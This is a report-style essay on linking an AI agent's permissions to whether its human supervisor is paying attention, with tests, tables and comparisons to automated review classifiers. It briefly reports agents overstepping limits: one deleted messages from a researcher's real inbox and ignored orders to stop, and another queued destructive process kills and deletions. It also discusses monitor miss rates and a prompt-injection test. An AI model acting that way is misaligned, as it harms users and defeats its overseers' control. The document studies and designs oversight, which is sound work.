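In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tested something very close to attention-linked permissions in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more, and on another it switched off every six minutes regardless of where the driver was looking. In both cases, it came back after a minute, provided the car was near the center of its lane and hardly moving sideways.

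Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane, whether the automation had switched off at a fixed time or when they were looking away. After about the first ten seconds, they steered more steadily if it had switched off at a fixed time. Their eyes also settled on the road more consistently in that case. Expecting the switch may have helped them, but they also had less to catch up on than when they had been looking away. The analysis covers 37 drivers in a simulator, which can't reproduce the fear of a real crash.

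Drivers can take hold of the controls much faster than they regain control of the car, and the time they need to take over varies a lot. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. They advise designers to plan for that whole range instead of the average. In an experiment described in Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along.

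A designer can't use these delays to work out how many seconds an agent's supervisor needs. A driver has to see where the car is now, while a supervisor may have to work out what an agent did over the past hour and why. The process operators whom Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early to catch up in this way. A driver who isn't ready also finds out immediately because the car wanders, whereas a supervisor who has misunderstood the agent's work may still feel ready.

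An agent can wait, so its supervisor can read for ten minutes before restoring its permission to delete records, and the main pressure to hurry is impatience.

### What to ask of a returning supervisor

Each way of restoring permissions demands something different from the supervisor, and a designer can combine them.

| Rule | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One click | Somebody has returned | The click can be a habit |
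| Summary of what happened | The supervisor had a chance to catch up | People may skip it, and it may omit the mistake |
| Review of a sample of actions | The supervisor looked at some real work | A small sample misses rare mistakes |
| Doing a step by hand | The supervisor can still do the task | It takes time and needs the right skills |
| Delay | Nothing by itself | People can spend it on something else |
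| Lockout after repeated lapses | Nothing about the supervisor's attention now | It also punishes people for false cuts |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that interfaces help supervisors regain awareness of the situation, and a summary fits that recommendation. It should start from the last reliable sign that the supervisor was paying attention, because the agent kept its full permissions from then until they were cut. The coding agent in the earlier example could make up to 60 changes to the live database in that time. A summary that began when permissions were cut would leave out the actions most likely to have done harm. Software other than the agent should compile the summary from the record of what changed.

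Reviewing a random sample of the agent's actions is weak protection against mistakes. Suppose the agent took 200 actions and four were wrong. A supervisor who reviews ten at random has about a 19% chance of seeing any of the four, and then has to recognize it as wrong. It is better to show the supervisor every payment, deletion and outgoing message, and sample only from the rest.

A delay before restoring permissions makes sense only if something checks what the supervisor does during it. Merat and colleagues' one-minute wait ended only if the driver was steering well. For an agent, the equivalent might be to keep payments blocked until the supervisor has opened the list of recent payments and answered a question about it.

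Lockouts protect the task from a supervisor whose attention keeps lapsing, but someone still has to be in charge. Tesla could suspend Autopilot for a week because the owner could still drive the car. If a company locks an employee out of supervising an agent that handles customer refunds, the refunds stop unless a colleague takes over. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors to keep them attentive, and a company that does this would have someone ready to step in.

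### Twenty-five decisions after 40 minutes

Suppose an agent handles orders and messages for an online shop, and its supervisor goes into a meeting for 40 minutes. The agent loses permission to send, pay, delete or change records. It keeps reading and drafting, and queues the steps it can't take. The supervisor comes back to 25 decisions and has five minutes before the next meeting.

One of the 25 actions is a change to a supplier's bank details, requested in an email that a thief wrote to look as if it came from the supplier. If the supervisor clicks "Approve all", the shop's next payment to that supplier will go to the thief, and cutting the agent's permissions will only have delayed the mistake by 40 minutes. A bulk approval is a token response to all 25 actions from someone who has seen none of the work behind them.

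Going through the queue in order isn't much better. Five minutes split equally among 25 decisions is 12 seconds each, so the bank details get as much attention as a spelling correction. The software could instead group the decisions by what would happen if they were wrong.

| Decisions | Number | What the supervisor does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to unpublished product descriptions | 12 | Skims the list, since any error is easy to undo | 30 seconds |
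| Replies about delivery dates | 7 | Compares names and dates with the orders | 60 seconds |
| Refunds of $20 to $60 | 4 | Compares each amount with the order | 40 seconds |
| New bank details for a supplier | 1 | Looks for independent confirmation | 85 seconds |
| Deletion of 600 inactive accounts | 1 | Opens the list of accounts | 85 seconds |

The two most serious decisions now get about seven times as long, within the same five minutes. They should come first, before the supervisor tires. But since most of Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands even early in a session, the shop should also require a phone call to a number already on file before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. If there isn't time to call, the bank change stays in the queue. The deletion also stays there if the supervisor can't tell whether the accounts are inactive.

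Grouping also creates risks. A reply about a delivery date might include another customer's address, and a supervisor skimming seven similar messages could easily miss it. The software should therefore pull out anything that differs from the rest of its group. It should also sort the requests itself, based on what each action would change, because an agent that could label its own requests might put a dangerous one among the spelling corrections. Finally, it should check that nothing relevant has changed during the 40 minutes, such as a colleague paying one of the refunds.

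The supervisor can approve a queued action without restoring the permission behind it. If another meeting is about to start, they can approve the four refunds but still not let the agent issue more. When they come back for longer, they could restore each permission after reviewing the related work, so they would check the replies before letting the agent send them again and the payments before letting it pay again.

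### Cuts that people will put up with

A thorough review suits a supervisor who has been away, but a false cut would impose the same review on one who was paying attention. In the invented example used earlier to compare signals, the best rule wrongly cut permissions in 70 of 700 attentive periods, or one in ten. If each period lasts ten minutes, a supervisor who pays attention for an eight-hour day would face about 4.8 false cuts. A five-minute review after each would waste about 24 minutes.

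A lockout makes this much worse. If the cuts are independent and three in a day trigger a lockout, that perfectly attentive supervisor would be locked out on about 87% of days. People in that position will look for a way to turn the system off, especially if, like Operator's users, they wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Merat and colleagues concluded that regularly switching off automation is not a particularly practical way to keep drivers involved.

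Milder cuts are less disruptive but may teach people only how to avoid them. By the third cut in the simulator, about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by keeping their head and eyes toward the road. They were looking in the right place but, as with the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel, may not have been paying more attention. If supervisors can undo every cut with one click, they have little reason to change their behavior.

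A designer can avoid much of this conflict by making the effort of restoring permissions depend on what happened during the lapse. If the agent only read files and has nothing in its queue, one click is enough, however long the supervisor was away. If it sent 30 messages before the cut, the supervisor should have to look at them before the agent can send more. Most false cuts would then take seconds to reverse, because an attentive supervisor would usually return before much had built up. A cut that can be reversed with one click may still not teach anyone anything, but it blocks payments and deletions while it lasts.

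A lockout should require stronger evidence than a lack of keyboard activity. The system could count only missed planted checks that a second check confirms, or warnings that went unanswered while a risky action was waiting. Supervisors should also be able to dispute a cut in permissions that they think was a mistake. If many do, the signal or the timer probably needs fixing before anyone blames the supervisors.

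## Testing the design and comparing it with the alternatives

Supervisors can report that the system cut an agent's permissions while they were paying attention, but they rarely report a lapse it missed, because they don't know that the agent kept its permissions while they were distracted. An operator or auditor who wants to know how well a design works has to stage lapses and check whether the system cuts the agent's permissions.

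Documentation is a poor substitute for testing. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about systems that act on a user's behalf, favoring those with detailed technical descriptions. Forty clearly explained how the software controlled access to tools, but only six clearly explained where a checkpoint would interrupt the agent, and only two explained clearly how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have better controls than they publish, but an auditor has to test them to find out.

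### An acceptance test

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a test of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, not just whether an approval button exists. The table adapts these measures to attention-linked permissions. The pass marks are examples for an office agent that sends messages and makes payments. Operators should set their own before they see any results.

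| Measure | How to test it | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| False cuts | 40 hours of attentive work, with long stretches of silent reading | At most five |
| Missed lapses: absence | 60 staged departures | None |
| Missed lapses: habitual clicking | 60 staged spells of answering without reading | At most 12 |
| Unattended exposure | A harmless test action every five seconds until the tool refuses it | No payment or message later than two minutes into a lapse |
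| Harm from interrupted tasks | 60 forced cuts at random points | Every task ends in its planned safe state |
| Disabling | Eight weeks of ordinary use | Switched off or bypassed in under 5% of sessions |
| Errors caught after restoration | Known errors in the queue and in work done before the cut | More than in a group whose agent kept its permissions |

The tester stages an absence by sending the supervisor a private signal at a random moment, such as a buzz on a phone, and the supervisor then stops watching the agent. Some supervisors should lock the screen, some should walk off with the agent's page still open, and others should start different work on the same computer. A lapse counts as missed if the agent still has its permissions a minute after the timer and warning should have ended.

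Habitual clicking is harder to stage, because a person told to click without reading is only acting. The tester could instead give supervisors a real reason to answer prompts without reading them, by asking them to keep the agent running while paying them for correct answers to a quiz on a second screen. A long session with many harmless prompts, and an occasional planted one to check whether the supervisor is reading, would show how often the habit develops by itself.

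The tester also has to decide what counts as approval. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw a video of an agent at work and signaled approval by letting it play on. In an acceptance test, that rule would record a sleeping supervisor as approving every step.

Exposure lasts until the tool rejects the agent's action, which may happen after a control panel shows "paused". A one-cent payment between two test accounts is a good action to test with. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent instead began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

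The silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a useful model for measuring errors caught after restoration, because it recorded separately how thorough people felt, what they checked and whether they fixed the defect. An acceptance test should count only the fixes. Participants saw their results halfway through the experiment. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterwards, so a test that includes feedback partway through may overstate how well supervisors do on an ordinary day.

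Tests should use the people who will do the job. In the same experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar test in a non-binding guide to the EU's rules. In its "forced error" mode, a system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its supervisors rely on it too much. AESIA limits this mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. A copy of the system with invented customers and money meets that condition. A planted check during live work avoids the danger only if the software changes nothing except the text the supervisor sees.

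### What a clean result shows

If the design detects all 60 staged absences and the trials are independent, the result rules out miss rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 4%. With a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.049. At a 4% miss rate, a supervisor who leaves ten times a day would have an undetected absence about every two or three days. Ruling out miss rates above 1% with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials would raise the upper limit from about 5% to about 7.7%.

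A similar calculation applies to false cuts. Twenty hours of attentive work without a false cut is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15 an hour, or 1.2 in an eight-hour day.

These limits assume that the trials are independent. Ten departures by each of six people provide weaker evidence than one departure by each of 60, because a person who always leaves in the same way mostly repeats the same test. Habitual clicking needs separate trials, because the absence trials don't measure it. The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent becomes much faster or gains a tool, since either change can invalidate an earlier pass.

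### Signs of failure in everyday use

Between tests, an operator can look for warning signs in the logs.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Most cuts come during the agent's longest turns | The timer treats quiet reading as absence |
| Supervisors answer nearly every prompt within a second or two | Habitual clicking |
| Signs of presence arrive at regular intervals, or continue overnight | An object, a script or the agent is producing them |
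| Supervisors create standing approvals soon after the launch | Too many prompts |
| Changes keep appearing after a cut | A queue, a sub-agent or a password that the cut didn't reach |
| Supervisors clear a long queue seconds after returning | Bulk approval |
| Colleagues keep repairing half-finished work | Nobody chose a safe state |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking for authorization too often produces fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too seldom lets an agent keep using outdated authority. Standing approvals that come from fatigue are easy to mistake for trust in the agent. If standing approvals multiply after an operator shortens the timer, the change may have expanded what the agent can do unsupervised.

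### Four alternatives

An operator could also put the same effort into a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting whether the supervisor is paying attention. The main options are to have a program review each action, isolate the agent from anything valuable, add a second supervisor, or schedule reviews of finished work.

| Measure | Attention-linked permissions | Automated review | Isolation | Second supervisor | Review of finished work |
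|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work wrongly stopped | When an attentive person seems absent | When a harmless action looks risky | Whenever a task needs something outside | When the second person is slow or mistaken | None during the run |
| Supervisor absent | Detects most cases | Still works | Damage stays inside | Works if the other person is there | Expected |
| Supervisor clicking from habit | Misses many cases | Mostly still works | Damage stays inside until someone releases it | Helps a little | Errors pass the review |
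| Unattended exposure | Timer, warning and time to cut | Only actions it misjudges | None outside | Until one of them notices | The whole run |
| Harm from interrupted tasks | High without a safe state | Low if the agent finds another way | Low | Low | None |
| Reason to switch it off | False cuts | Blocks and delays | Setup work | Wages | Long reviews |
| Errors caught afterwards | Depends on the review at restoration | Needs a separate review | When work leaves isolation | Somewhat more | All depends on this review |

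Isolation gives the strongest protection while the agent works, because an agent with only test data can't delete real records. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the network or the host computer can no longer be fully isolated. Most useful work also has to leave the isolated environment eventually, and if a developer approves the finished code without reading it, isolation has only delayed the lapse in supervision. Isolation suits research and drafting well, but can't help an agent whose job is to answer customers.

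Two supervisors would still miss most dangerous commands if they were like Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of them. If both reviewed every command independently, at least one would catch a dangerous command about 25% of the time, and it would take about 16 people to match the classifier's 89%. Real pairs would probably do worse, because tired reviewers tend to miss the same things and each may rely on the other. A second person is more useful as a replacement for an absent supervisor than as an additional reviewer of the same prompts.

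Reviewing only finished work takes the least attention and suits work that stays reversible until someone accepts it, such as Nuro's overnight research runs. If an agent sends messages or makes payments overnight, the review comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls telling someone about an already irreversible action notification, not control. AESIA also advises against relying on after-the-fact review for high-risk uses.

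Waiting until the end to check an agent's work can be slow even when mistakes are reversible, because later steps may build on an early error. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirmations during a task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred them. In the team's earlier research, people were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end.

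### The case for automated review

Automated review is the strongest alternative because it doesn't depend on the supervisor. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. The company argued that approving each command had become a habit for many users and was now the weaker check.

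Most users approve nearly everything or find ways around the prompts, so a classifier would seldom replace careful review. The classifier also did far better than Anthropic's testers and, unlike them, got no worse in long sessions. If a safeguard's performance doesn't decline over a session, there is no need to detect whether the supervisor is tired.

The classifier also interrupts people less. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent taking 12 actions a minute for eight hours would face about 23 false blocks. The agent usually responds to a block by trying a safer route, so most of these blocks don't interrupt the supervisor. In the invented example used to compare signals, the best rule for detecting lapses in attention wrongly cut the agent's permissions about five times a day, and interrupted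 a person each time.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats have any interruptions. They also ran the same test cases repeatedly to find ones the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, which usually meant its instructions were unclear. Developers can repeat such tests thousands of times, but an operator testing human attention needs a new person for each independent trial.

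In one example from Anthropic's own work, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An inactivity timer would have stopped them only if the supervisor had already been away long enough to trigger it.

Two outside tests give the case limited support. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic improve it, after which its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, so 72 is the fairer sample size, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is still consistent with a success rate of up to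 about 4% on similar ones. Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so this test shows little about how much protection the classifier adds.

If a program catches most dangerous actions whether or not anyone is watching, linking permissions to the supervisor's attention may add interruptions and surveillance but little safety.

### The reply

Classifiers also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping in its test, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced the false blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. A designer choosing a timer faces the same trade-off between missed dangerous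 actions and false blocks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, a request that did not clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history. Earlier approval of a similar action could also mislead the classifier. The user may have given that approval without much thought, so approving actions out of habit can weaken automated review as well.

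Auto mode's fallback also needs an attentive supervisor. After repeated blocks, auto mode stops the agent and returns to manual approval, so the supervisor has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted things that looked dangerous. The agent waits safely while the supervisor is away, but a supervisor who returns after three hours and approves the requests without reading them could do a lot of harm. When Claude Code runs with no way to ask a person, auto mode ends the process instead. A designer could apply the same caution to other sessions by keeping the blocked kind of action unavailable until the supervisor has looked at what the agent tried to do.

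Even satisfied users keep some decisions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Nuro who switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but their exceptions show where a lapse in attention still matters.

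The invented example can also show how the safeguards might combine. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions: 700 while its supervisor is attentive, 150 while the supervisor is absent and 150 while the supervisor is clicking from habit. The supervisor stops 5% of them when clicking from habit and none when absent. The attention-linked design uses the best rule from that example and blocks every dangerous action while permissions are cut. This simplification ignores the time before each cut, when the agent can still do harm. Automated review misses 17% of dangerous actions, whether or not the supervisor would have caught them. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through.

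| Safeguard | If an attentive supervisor stops 80% | If an attentive supervisor stops 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 43% | 87% |
| Supervisor with attention-linked permissions | 21% | 60% |
| Automated review alone | 17% | 17% |
| Automated review and supervisor | 7% | 15% |
| Automated review and supervisor with attention-linked permissions | 4% | 10% |

Automated review alone does better than attention-linked permissions in both columns, so an operator who can have only one should usually choose automated review. Adding attention-linked permissions to it still removes between a third and half of what would otherwise get through. The contribution of human judgment in the last two rows is probably too high, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that its classifier missed. Cutting permissions, by contrast, blocks a payment whether or not a person or program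 recognizes that the payment is wrong.

The extra protection comes with the same number of false cuts as before. It is easiest to justify for the few actions that people already insist on checking themselves, and hardest for ordinary file edits.

### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives two examples of such systems: a smart insulin pump and a program for granting public aid. An agent that writes code or sorts email would usually fall outside this category.

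The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable supervisors to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it "in a safe state" and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, given the evidence that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. For remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

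These duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the EU postponed the rules for one group of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't require a system to do less when its supervisor stops paying attention. It gives the supervisor the means to step in, such as a stop button, but a stop button is no use during a lapse. One could still argue that a provider should design for lapses, because nobody is effectively overseeing a system whose supervisor has left. AESIA's guide has no rule for withdrawing autonomy either, and recommends training and deliberate errors to counter automation bias.

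A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities, covers managing the risks of agents. It recommends "graduated autonomy", in which operators relax approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. Permissions then depend on the agent's record rather than on whether its supervisor is paying attention. An agent can therefore gain permissions while supervision weakens, because a long record of success also makes supervisors stop checking.

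The companion report comes close to attention-linked permissions in two places. It lists Operator's watch mode as an example of structured oversight, and it describes an Amazon framework in which systems automatically reduce their own autonomy after a security event. But the report does not recommend watch mode as a general requirement, and a supervisor's absence is not a security event. No AI rule or official guidance appears to require an agent's autonomy to shrink when its supervision lapses. Rules for some other machines have a similar requirement. American locomotives, and cars under UN Regulation 171, must stop if the operator doesn't respond.

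### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared the harm done by AI agents with and without attention-linked permissions. Yan compared three ways of granting permission, but none responded to the supervisor's attention. Dissanayake and colleagues measured lapses without changing what the agent could do. The driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues linked automation to attention, but it measured drivers' steering and gaze.

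A useful trial would randomly assign supervisors to an agent with fixed permissions or one with attention-linked permissions, then count the damage to a realistic copy of their work. If serious harm occurred in 6% of ordinary sessions and attention-linked permissions halved that rate, researchers would need about 745 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the same people supervised several sessions.

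The trial should also include a group whose agents lose their permissions just as often, but at random times. Any agent that can't send, pay or delete for part of the day will do less damage, so a comparison with random cuts is needed to show whether detecting the supervisor's attention reduces damage further.
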